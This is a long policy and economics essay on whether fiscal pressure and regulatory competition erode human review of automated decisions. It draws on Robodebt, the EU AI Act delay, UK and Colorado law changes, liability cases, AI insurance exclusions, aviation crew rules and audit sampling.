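Robodebt and MiDAS were both simple automation, not modern AI. Robodebt's central calculation was a division that anyone could do by hand. A current AI model might well detect from a person's payslips that the work had stopped in June, but only if the agency collected the payslips. The two cases are therefore weak evidence of how often today's AI would make mistakes, but better evidence of what an agency under financial pressure may do with any tool that lets it decide without staff.

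### When an error counts as a saving

An agency that claims a false debt can gain money, at least until somebody challenges the claim, whereas a lender that approves a bad loan loses money. Suppose an agency sends out demands for $1,000 each, one in five is false, and everyone pays. If an officer checked every file at a cost of $50 each and caught every error, wrongly billed people would save an average of $200 per file. The agency would be $250 worse off per file: $50 in wages and $200 in lost collections.

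Human Services found in its own analysis in December 2014 that averaging inflated the debts it calculated by about 13%. In a savings forecast, that increase would look like better enforcement.

This incentive doesn't depend on market rivalry, and it should be strongest when an agency takes money from people or refuses them a benefit. An agency that pays out too much bears the loss itself, so it has more reason to keep a reviewer.

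Even so, Robodebt's forecast was too optimistic. According to barnoldlaw's reprint of the inquiry's overview, officers had already reviewed the 20,000 most suspicious files for each past year, and those files had probably yielded most of the money. The remaining discrepancies were less likely to be worth pursuing. The online system, which had replaced human checks of debts, also worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries.

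### American agencies in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon plans to automate decisions about which information is secret, and how secret, a task it has reserved for specially designated officials. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that an October memo ordered a small trial within six months. If the trial succeeds, an AI-backed system would become the department's single authoritative reference for original classification decisions.

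An Air Force notice called the existing "manual, human-intensive" process incompatible with the volume and speed of modern information, and described a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. The Pentagon also has a reason that Human Services lacked, which is that the officials who now classify information often make mistakes and keep too much secret, and AI could make fewer errors. But a wrong label could expose a military plan, and Josh Wallin, a researcher at a Washington think tank, told Lawrence that AI might misclassify information faster than people do.

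The trial has produced no results yet, and the Pentagon could still have officials approve the system's choices. It is also an imperfect test of agencies without rivals, since defence officials argue more generally that the military can't forgo AI while its adversaries use it. The reasons given in the memo, however, are delay, errors and trapped data.

Civilian agencies face pressure from the White House, which ordered them in February 2025 to plan large staff cuts and told them in April to speed up their use of AI (Caputo, 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). Their latest inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI, of which 445 are "high-impact". The total doesn't show how many of these systems make decisions or who checks them. But an agency that loses staff while it adds AI will have fewer people to check it, even if nobody decides to abolish review.

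Human procedure can be very slow, which makes automation appealing. Caputo gives the example of an air-pollution standard. The government took three years to change one number, and officials had to process 700,000 public comments.

### Who restores human review?

Robodebt's targets couldn't leave as a firm's customers can, so correction depended on people outside the department. Many objected before anything changed:

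| When | Who raised the problem | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' policy staff and lawyers | The Cabinet proposal left out averaging |
| December 2016 | Journalists and welfare groups | Ministers defended the scheme |
| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government | A Social Services official misled the investigation, and its report endorsed the scheme's rules |
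| By 2018 | Members of an appeals tribunal | Human Services corrected individual debts but kept averaging |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors, in draft advice | Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it |
| 2019 | Two people who sued in the Federal Court | The government's top legal adviser rejected averaging, and the scheme stopped in November |

The tribunal's failure to stop the scheme is the most worrying of these for human review. Its members had authority over individual cases and repeatedly ruled that averaging couldn't prove a debt. But the tribunal didn't publish these rulings, and Human Services could comply with each one without changing how it treated everyone else. In the first of the 2019 lawsuits, the department recalculated the woman's debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on the method. A right to appeal can therefore help the few people who use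 it without changing the agency's practice.

The Australian Government's response to the inquiry attributes the end of Robodebt to the Federal Court rather than to ministers changing their minds. The previous government's political opponents wrote the response, but the sequence of events supports its account.

Once courts or legislators act, an agency can restore human review more easily than a firm can, because it has no business to lose to a rival. It needs only the money and the instruction. After the robodebt inquiry, the minister Bill Shorten said the government had created "literally 1000s" of permanent public-service jobs, according to InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023). Shorten didn't say how many of these staff would check decisions.

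A future government could cut those jobs again to save money, so some proposed remedies aim at the incentive itself. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the official inquiry, recommended that departments document the assumptions behind any forecast savings and give them to the finance department to test. It also asked the government to consider a body that would audit automated decisions. Caputo proposes that American courts defer to agencies that properly audit their AI, which would give agencies an incentive to look for their own mistakes.

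Robodebt and MiDAS are well known because they failed and people sued, so they can't show how often agencies drop human review or how often doing so causes little harm. But they do show that an agency can drop human review even when no competitor is threatening to take the agency's place.

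## Do governments compete by weakening human oversight rules?

A welfare office has no competitors, but countries and states compete with one another for companies. Complying with their rules costs companies money, as taxes and wages do. Regulatory competition means setting rules to attract or keep businesses that could move elsewhere. Such competition could weaken laws that require all firms to keep human oversight, which are meant to protect firms from competitive pressure to remove it.

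### How a rule becomes part of the price

Suppose two countries each have one large lender, which pays $5 million a year in tax. Both countries require human review of loan applications, which costs each lender $1 million a year and prevents $3 million of harm to each country's citizens from wrongful refusals. If one country repeals its rule and the other's lender moves there, the first country gains $5 million in tax and its citizens lose $3 million. The second country can win its lender back by repealing its own rule. Each country then has the tax it started with, and its citizens are $3 million worse off.

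This only works if moving costs the lender less than $1 million a year and frees it from the rule. Leaving a country frees a company from rules on firms based there, but not from rules that protect the country's residents, unless it also stops serving them. Most human oversight laws protect residents. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers companies that sell AI systems in the EU wherever they are based, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A government may still loosen such a rule because it fears that local firms will grow more slowly or that foreign ones will withhold their products.

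### Race to the bottom, useful competition or trading up

The classic dispute is about Delaware, the legal home of about two-thirds of America's largest companies. A company can adopt Delaware's company law by filing papers there, without moving an office. William Cary, a former head of the SEC, argued in *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974) that this had started a race to the bottom. In his view, managers largely choose where to incorporate, so states that want incorporation fees write laws that favor managers at shareholders' expense.

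Ralph Winter, a law professor, replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company incorporated in a state that let managers cheat them. The company would find it harder to raise money, so managers would have reason to choose laws that investors like. Roberta Romano developed this view in *The Genius of American Corporate Law* (1993) and argued that competition helps states find out which rules work.

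Winter's argument doesn't carry over well to human oversight. Shareholders can pay less for a share, but a creditworthy loan applicant whom a model wrongly rejects has no comparable way to put pressure on the firm. Competition between governments should therefore be least useful where the harm falls on people who have no business to withdraw from the firm.

Strict rules can also spread. David Vogel's *Trading Up* (1995) describes a "California effect". California set tighter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers that had already built cleaner cars for its large market had less reason to oppose the same limits elsewhere. Anu Bradford applied a similar idea to the EU in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). A firm will follow a strict EU rule worldwide if the European market is too valuable to give up and selling two versions of a product costs more than selling the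 compliant one everywhere.

### What happened with charters and pollution

Studies of company charters give some support to both Cary and Winter. Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen (2003) found that states with laws that make hostile takeovers difficult, and so protect managers' jobs, kept more of their local companies. They estimated that adopting all the standard anti-takeover laws raised the share of local companies incorporated in the state from 23% to 49%. In support of Winter, Robert Daines (2001) found that companies incorporated in Delaware were worth about 5% more than similar companies elsewhere. But Guhan Subramanian (2004) found this advantage only among small companies, and not after 1996.

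Delaware also provides a recent example of good evidence for regulatory competition. After Tesla and several other companies moved their legal homes to other states, Delaware made it easier in March 2025 for controlling shareholders to defend their deals in court. The state gets more than a fifth of its general revenue from companies incorporated there, so it stood to lose a lot of money if more of them left. No government earns comparable fees from hosting firms that use AI without human review.

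Pollution rules are closer to oversight rules because they protect people outside the firm. Michael Greenstone (2002) compared American counties that faced stricter regulation because they had failed federal air-quality standards with counties that had met them. Over 15 years, the stricter counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others, roughly 3% of American factory jobs at the time. Some of those jobs probably moved to the other counties, so the country lost fewer overall.

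Firms do respond to stricter rules, but governments don't necessarily loosen their rules as a result. David Konisky (2007) studied how strictly US states enforced federal pollution laws and found that they followed the states they competed with for investment, whether those states tightened enforcement or loosened it. A race to the bottom predicts that they would follow only the loosening.

### What Europe's oversight laws demand

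The EU has two main rules on human oversight, and neither requires a person to approve every decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

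Article 14 of the AI Act governs the design of "high-risk" AI, which includes systems that score borrowers, rank job applicants or decide who gets public benefits. Developers must build these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override their output and stop them. Another article requires organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. A lender could meet Article 14 by having a clerk monitor the system and intervene when needed, without approving each decision. The main exception is identifying people remotely, for instance by their faces, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

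Since 2025, Europe, Britain and Colorado have all reconsidered rules of this kind, with different results:

| Law | Delayed, narrowed or repealed? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Delayed by 12 or 16 months | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | None of these, though the European Commission proposed to narrow it | In force unchanged |
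| UK rules on automated decisions | Narrowed | New version in force since February 2026 |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Delayed, then repealed before it took effect | Narrower replacement due on January 1, 2027 |

### The EU's digital omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several EU technology laws. The part on the AI Act became law on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. Those duties now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

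The delay will affect some systems for longer than 16 months. A high-risk system that is already on sale when the duties start is exempt from them unless its design later changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore sell the same tool for years without building in the oversight that Article 14 requires.

The omnibus does not change Article 14's wording but narrows some related rules. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. A new definition of "safety component" excludes AI meant only for convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger people or property. Industrial machinery moves out of the AI Act's main rules, but the Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

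The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and national authorities, which threatened to raise costs too much. It also mentions competitiveness, but in a passage about helping firms that must follow two sets of product rules.

The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the requested standards by October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated in October 2026). Even a government with no rivals would have had trouble enforcing rules before anyone had settled how to comply with them.

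The Commission had proposed tying the start of the duties to the readiness of standards and guidance. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes, so the duties will wait until the end of 2027 even if the standards and guidance are ready sooner. Lateness alone therefore doesn't explain the form of the delay. Fixed dates make planning easier, but they also guarantee the relief that companies had asked for. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had publicly called for a two-year pause.

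This is good evidence of lobbying and of worry about competitiveness, but weaker evidence of regulatory competition in the strict sense, because a company that left Europe would still be subject to the Act if it sold its system there. Meta withheld some AI models from Europe in 2024, but it complained about unpredictable regulation in general, and its dispute with regulators was over training data, not human oversight.

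Some critics think the omnibus gave companies too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels mainly gained time for itself. That judgment will look right if the duties start in December 2027 as written. Another postponement would be harder to blame on the standards, particularly if the rest are finished by then.

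### The change to Article 22 that governments dropped

The omnibus also has a privacy part, which is still a proposal. The Commission wanted to state that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract, and so fully automated, even if a person could have made it. A lender would then not have to worry that a court might ask why a clerk couldn't decide. Applicants would have kept the right to ask for a person to step in afterwards.

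Officials justified the privacy package by citing "the urgency of restoring Europe's competitiveness", according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. But in early 2026 the Council, where national governments negotiate, circulated a draft that appeared to drop the change to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). EDRi is a network of digital rights groups that had campaigned against the change. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business confederation, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the privacy reforms had taken a step in completely the wrong direction.

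The governments agreed their position on October 21. *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White) quotes the Irish minister Thomas Byrne, who said the measures would "boost competitiveness and innovation". It describes changes on AI training, cookies and incident reports, but none to Article 22. The European Parliament should settle its own position in February, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Parliament and the governments must then negotiate, and the Article 22 change could return. So far, though, governments that all say they want a more competitive Europe have not changed its best-known right to human review.

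### Britain allows more automated decisions

Britain kept its own copy of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Article 22 of that copy. Organisations may now make serious decisions entirely by machine in most cases, without fitting one of the old exceptions. They must tell people about the decision, let them respond, and involve a human if asked. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement, so a future government could weaken or strengthen the test without a new Act.

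The change moves human review from before the decision to after it. It matters less to lenders than to some other organisations, because lenders could often already rely on the contract exception.

The government promoted the legislation as worth £10 billion to the economy over ten years. That figure covers all of the legislation, including digital identity checks and maps of underground pipes, so it is a poor measure of what the changes to the rule on automated decisions are worth. There is no good public evidence that firms left Britain, or threatened to leave, because of the old rule.

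Europe's large market also limited how far Britain could loosen its rules. British firms benefit from an EU decision that lets personal data flow freely from Europe to Britain, which the Commission can withdraw if British data protection falls too far below Europe's. The Commission renewed the decision in December 2025, after the Act passed.

### Colorado and Washington

Colorado is the best evidence for regulatory competition. Its 2024 AI Act was the first broad American law on high-risk AI. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination, assess their systems' impact and, where technically feasible, let people appeal to a human. Legislators postponed the Act from February to June 2026, then repealed it in May 2026 before it took effect, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

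Colorado's replacement law drops the duties of care and impact assessment and relies on disclosure, correction of data and human review on request, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* sets demanding requirements for that review. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output.

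But companies owe this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". This replaces the old law's exception for what technology couldn't do with one for what a business can't reasonably afford. If lenders cut their prices after dropping human review, a lender that kept it could argue that review was no longer commercially reasonable, and the legal duty would shrink as competition increased. Colorado's attorney general has until January 1, 2027 to adopt rules on human review, which could close this gap.

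Many in the technology industry warned that the 2024 law would make firms avoid doing business in Colorado, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Firms would have had to give up their Colorado customers to escape the law, since moving an office out of the state wouldn't have exempted them. The law never took effect, so nobody can know how many would have left the market.

Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, was more explicit when he vetoed a similar bill in March 2025, arguing that it would harm job creation and make it harder to attract investment. The theory predicts that officials will give this kind of reason, but a governor who disliked the bill for other reasons might have given it too.

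Colorado was also under pressure from the federal government, which isn't competing with it for business. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed an order that criticised Colorado's law and told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over such laws. The privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* describes the law as a prime target of the administration. Elon Musk's company x.AI also sued, and its case could still delay the law's replacement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

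Legislators therefore had at least three reasons for the repeal: fear of losing business, the cost of compliance and the risk of losing in court. They acted on all of them at once, so the repeal can't show how much competition between states mattered.

Rivalry between countries is easier to see in US federal policy. The stated aim of Trump's order is to sustain American "global AI dominance" through light national regulation. A single national rule would end any race between US states, but it would also stop a strict state rule from spreading as California's car standards did. The effect on human oversight would depend on what the national rule required.

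### New duties since 2025

Some governments have added oversight duties while others loosened theirs. California approved rules in September 2025 that give people a right to opt out of some automated decisions, but a company does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer (DLA Piper, 2026). This gives companies a reason to employ reviewers. Colorado's replacement law also covers insurance and public benefits, which California's rules do not.

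Arizona passed a law in 2025 that requires a medical professional to review a health insurance claim before the insurer denies it as medically unnecessary. South Korea competes hard for technology investment, yet its AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires human oversight of "high-impact" systems, a duty much like Article 14. However, its government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

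It is less clear that firms spread strict oversight rules to other countries. When the GDPR took effect in 2018, Microsoft offered the regulation's main privacy rights, such as access to one's data, to customers worldwide. Firms can more easily limit human review to places that require it. A lender can look up where an applicant lives and offer appeals only to Europeans, because each appeal costs money and nothing forces the lender to treat all applicants alike. A stop button or a screen that explains a score is part of the software, and removing it for other countries may cost more than leaving it in. By Bradford's reasoning, the design rules in Article 14 of the AI Act should therefore spread further than the right to human intervention in Article 22 of the GDPR. However, these design features provide only nominal oversight if nobody has to use them.

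### What a weaker mandate loses

Weakening a legal duty matters less if the duty wasn't working. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and finds that most require people to do things that research suggests they do badly, such as judging when an algorithm is wrong. Green argues that these policies can also do harm, because they make flawed systems look acceptable and let agencies blame the person overseeing the system. He proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before they start using it.

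If Green is right, a country that repeals a requirement for a rushed signature may lose very little. Colorado's new definition of human review could even protect people better than the vaguer right it replaced, if companies apply it. The delay to Article 14 is harder to dismiss, because that article deals with some of the causes of failure Green identifies, including automation bias and reviewers without enough information. The omnibus also postpones the Act's separate duty on organisations to assign oversight to trained people, whom a firm would need to take decisions back from an AI system.

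Human review on request, which Britain and Colorado now rely on, costs firms so little that it should seldom drive them away. Suppose a lender's model refuses 40 of every 100 applicants, and 5% of those refused ask for a person to review the decision. If each appeal takes a clerk an hour at $30, the two appeals cost $60, or 60 cents per application, compared with $4 per application for reading every file. But the cost is low mainly because few people appeal. If wrongly refused applicants appeal no more often than other refused applicants, even a perfect reviewer would correct only one wrongful refusal in twenty.

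## Under what conditions does human oversight stay competitive?

Having a clerk read every file costs a lender far more than handling the occasional appeal. The lender can still compete if the clerks catch errors that the model misses and that would have cost it money, if customers will pay extra for a person, if competition is too slow or weak for higher costs to hurt it much, or if all its rivals are required to do the same. Several of these conditions weaken as AI improves, so oversight that pays for itself today may stop doing so.

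### When people catch what computers miss

Chess shows how a human contribution can fade. IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but for years afterwards a person and a computer together could beat a computer alone. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed any mix of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. In his 2010 essay "The Chess Master and the Computer", Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good way of working with it was better than a strong computer alone.

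Nobody has established when this advantage ended. In a similar event in 2014, human–computer teams won 53 games and computers alone won 42, according to Kevin Kelly's *The Inevitable* (2016), but those totals are hard to interpret without knowing how many of each took part. There is little later evidence. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult computers, nearly all top-level games now end in draws. The people may be adding nothing, or the computers may already play so well that even a helpful person can't turn a draw into a win.

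A chess player learns the result of a game within hours or months and can see whether overruling the computer helped. A lender gets much slower feedback, so it could keep clerks long after they had stopped helping, or dismiss them while they were still useful. Clerks can also find information the computer lacks, by phoning an employer or asking about a lawsuit. Chess players don't have this advantage, because a chess computer already has the full position.

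A rule that binds every competitor and customer demand for human involvement can keep people in charge of decisions that machines make better. Professional chess has survived, even though a program on a phone can beat the world champion, because organisers ban computer help for every player and audiences want to watch people.

### Making a firm pay for harm to others

In the earlier lending example, a $4 review prevented $2 of losses to the lender and $5 of losses to other people. The lender won't pay for that review by choice. The review would become profitable if the lender had to compensate victims for more than 40% of their losses. Liability law can force it to, but only if victims discover the harm, sue and win. If one victim in ten gets full compensation, the lender pays only 50 cents of the $5 and still loses money on the review.

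A small case in British Columbia, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Civil Resolution Tribunal, 2024), removed one way of avoiding the cost. A customer whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that travellers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after flying. Another page on the airline's website said that they couldn't apply after flying, and Air Canada refused the refund.

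Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told the customer. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers don't have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Business Law Today points out that the ruling isn't a court decision, so it carries less weight as a precedent.

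Avoiding an award the size of the one Air Canada paid wouldn't justify paying a person to check every chat. Suppose one chat in 5,000 contains an error like the one in that case and each check costs C$1. Catching one error would then cost at least C$5,000, about six times the award. Having an employee test the chatbot's answers against the fare rules before launch and after each change would be far cheaper.

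Larger damages awards could give firms a financial reason to keep closer control of their AI systems. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver was using its Autopilot system and had reached for a dropped phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The jury held the company liable even though the driver was supposed to be supervising the car. If other juries reason the same way, a nominal human overseer will give firms less legal protection.

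Liability may also reach the companies that supply AI. In May 2025, a federal judge in California ruled that an age-discrimination claim against Workday, which sells hiring software, could proceed on behalf of other job applicants too. The ruling was preliminary and didn't find that Workday had discriminated.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance can turn a rare future loss into a yearly premium. If an insurer charges a lender less for keeping skilled reviewers, the manager sees the saving in this year's accounts and doesn't have to wait for a disaster to see why the reviewers matter. But if the premium is the same either way, insurance weakens the lender's incentive to keep them, because the insurer pays for the errors.

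Many American insurers are instead refusing to cover AI. Verisk, whose standard forms insurers widely use, issued optional exclusions for generative AI with a January 2026 edition date. One removes cover for injury, property damage and some other harms arising from generative AI. A lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) has seen insurers increasingly ask state regulators for permission to use these forms. Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* describes a broader "absolute" exclusion, which removes cover whenever AI is involved. Adding a human reviewer wouldn't restore cover under such an exclusion.

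A firm without insurance pays for the harm its AI causes, up to the value of what it owns, so it has more reason to check the AI. A lender worth $1 million that causes $10 million of harm will go bankrupt and leave most of its victims unpaid. Being uninsured gives a firm this incentive only if it knows that it has no cover. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most brokers' clients haven't checked whether theirs have them.

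The wording is open to dispute. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the forms define generative AI as a trained model "with the ability to create content or responses". This clearly covers an agent that writes to loan applicants, but it may not cover a model that only produces a credit score. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, Saini (2026) reports a warning from John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

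New kinds of insurance may reward monitoring, but not necessarily monitoring by people. Harbor, a San Francisco startup, raised $10 million to monitor companies' AI agents, block bad decisions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) describes how established cyber insurers are also changing their policies to deal with agents. Insurers want fewer claims, so they have no reason to prefer human monitors to software that prevents the same losses.

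### When rivals compete on safety

If accidents are expensive for the firms that cause them, competition can increase spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that rents out a language model and several competing firms that use it, such as travel agencies with chatbots. Only the competing firms bear the cost of accidents, through fines or a damaged reputation, but both they and the provider can pay for extra safety training.

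In the model, safety training lowers a firm's costs, so the firm can take sales from its rivals. The firm counts those sales as a gain, but the industry as a whole doesn't. A firm's benefit from safety is therefore larger than the industry's by a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With five firms and γ at 0.8, the factor is about 3.7. If doubling the training data halves the cost of accidents, each firm then buys about 1.9 times as much safety training as would maximise the industry's profit.

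More competition doesn't always make models safer, because firms with smaller sales gain less from a safer model. Ignoring the provider's contribution, each firm in this example buys about 20% less safety training when there are five firms in the market than when there are two. The provider may also spend too little, because it recovers only part of the benefit through its fees. Tsoy finds a similar pattern when the provider is also liable.

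The result gives limited support to the claim that human oversight can stay competitive. Safety in the model comes from training data, which never makes the AI slower or less useful, whereas a clerk adds time and wages to every loan. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophes and assumes that AI doesn't let any firm drive out its competitors, though the displacement argument is that it will. The firms in the model invest in safety because accidents cost them money, but wrongful refusals seldom cost a lender money.

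### Loyal customers and slow contests

Customers often say they want to deal with a person, but they may still choose a cheaper or faster company that uses AI. In a December 2023 survey of 5,728 customers by the research firm Gartner, 64% said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. Saying so did not require them to pay more or wait longer.

The Swedish payments company Klarna is a better test, because it tried to do without people. In 2024 it reported that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach one, but it kept the assistant as an option.

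Customers can pay for human contact without getting human oversight, because the employee who answers the phone may have no power to change a decision. A lender that sold real human review as an extra would also attract applicants who expected other lenders' models to reject them. Some would be good borrowers with unusual incomes and others would be bad risks, so the service would be profitable only if its reviewers could tell them apart.

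Firms can also keep reviewers when customers don't respond much to price or speed. Fifth Third Bank, for example, had people underwrite all of its car loans in Khoei's data, although some of its rivals had automated nearly all of theirs. This protection depends on how much slower or more expensive the firm is than its rivals. A borrower may wait an extra hour for a familiar bank but not an extra week, and a rival can widen the gap by improving its AI.

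### Why airliners still have two pilots

Air travel is a favourable case for the idea that customers reward safety, because a crash kills an airline's own customers in public. Higgins (2025), in *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety*, puts the risk of dying on a US airline over the previous five years at almost zero, even though a collision over Washington in January 2025 killed all 64 people on an airliner.

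Competition has still undermined safety in aviation. Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model, and didn't tell pilots about software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and a congressional investigation found that commercial pressure had jeopardised safety. Askell and colleagues point out that consumers can't directly evaluate aviation software, so passengers couldn't have protected themselves by shopping around. Customers also have less reason to pay for other people's safety than for their own. Askell and colleagues give the example of faulty car brakes, which endanger pedestrians as well as the people in the car.

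European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in jets and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, so no airline can undercut another by using only one pilot on these flights. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency commissioned a study and concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that this would be as safe as flying with two.

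Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, give several reasons:

- **Illness:** A second pilot takes about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague is incapacitated, and can ask questions if something seems wrong. Current sensors are less accurate.
- **Cross-checking:** In a simulator, a pilot flying alone made a mistake in choosing an airport to divert to. It went uncorrected until the other pilot came back.
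- **Waking up:** People can think poorly for up to 35 minutes after sleep, so the resting pilot may be of little use in an emergency.
- **Toilet breaks:** Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between breaks on average, and each spell alone would last two hours or more.

The study didn't show that flying with one pilot is more dangerous. Crews who had just ended a rest period early did no worse in the simulator. However, few crews took part, and manufacturers hadn't given the researchers details of some planned systems. The outcome depended on the burden of proof, which fell on supporters of the change. They had to demonstrate equal safety, so uncertainty favoured keeping the second pilot. In most industries, a firm can remove a reviewer unless somebody else proves that doing so would cause harm.

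Airlines also had little to gain. Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit unless regulators extended the hours that pilots may work, so we can't tell from this case whether the rule would survive pressure from large savings. The pilots' federation IFALPA argues that automation can't make up for a missing pilot, though its members' jobs are at stake. Goytia (2025) reports in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* that EASA has moved its decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030. In the meantime, the agency wants new cockpit technology proven on flights with two pilots, so better AI could eventually weaken the case for the rule.

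### Moving oversight up a level

A firm that can't review every decision and stay competitive can still have people set the AI's goals and limits, audit samples of its decisions and keep the power to stop it. Stock exchanges and trading firms already control their computers this way.

Suppose a lender makes 2,000 loans a week and its model is wrong on 0.2% of them. Having clerks read every file, at $4 per file, costs $8,000 a week. They catch half of the four errors, which saves $4,000. Auditing one loan in fifty costs $160 a week. The lender is therefore about $200,000 a year better off with the audit than with full review, as long as nothing changes.

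Suppose a fault raises the error rate to 2%. Clerks who read every file would find about four errors a day and could report the problem that afternoon. Auditors who check 40 loans a week would find fewer than one error a week, even if they missed nothing. If they wait for three errors before concluding that something is wrong, they will take almost four weeks on average. By then the lender will have made about 150 faulty loans, costing $300,000 at $2,000 each. Auditing is still cheaper if such faults happen less often than about once every year and a half. A cap on weekly lending would limit the losses, and a larger sample would find the fault sooner.

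The $200,000 saving doesn't account for the harm to applicants, since most wrongful refusals go uncorrected unless the lender allows appeals. The lender also needs staff who can take over if it stops the AI. Its auditors could stay in practice by deciding a few real applications each week without seeing the model's answer. This would also reveal errors that might not show up in the model's own explanations.

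### What large companies say about human agency

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies (the top 100 and a random 100 from the next 900). It looked for statements acknowledging any of 24 risks from AI, one of which was loss of human agency, such as handing key decisions to AI.

Only four of the top 100 acknowledged that risk, all of them in the information sector, and none of the 100 smaller companies did. Saeri and colleagues estimate the share of the top 1,000 at 0.4%, with a margin of error that reaches 3.1%. By comparison, 41 of the top 100 acknowledged discrimination as a risk. None of the top 100 acknowledged the danger of racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't in the sample because neither was publicly listed.

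These statements are poor evidence of what companies do. A bank that writes at length about human agency may check its loan decisions less carefully than one that never mentions it. Silence about competition is also hard to interpret, since few companies would tell investors that a rival had forced them to cut safety checks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that public documents can't show internal practice. They found that 71 of the top 100 reported some measure against AI risks, but that companies rarely linked a measure to a particular risk.

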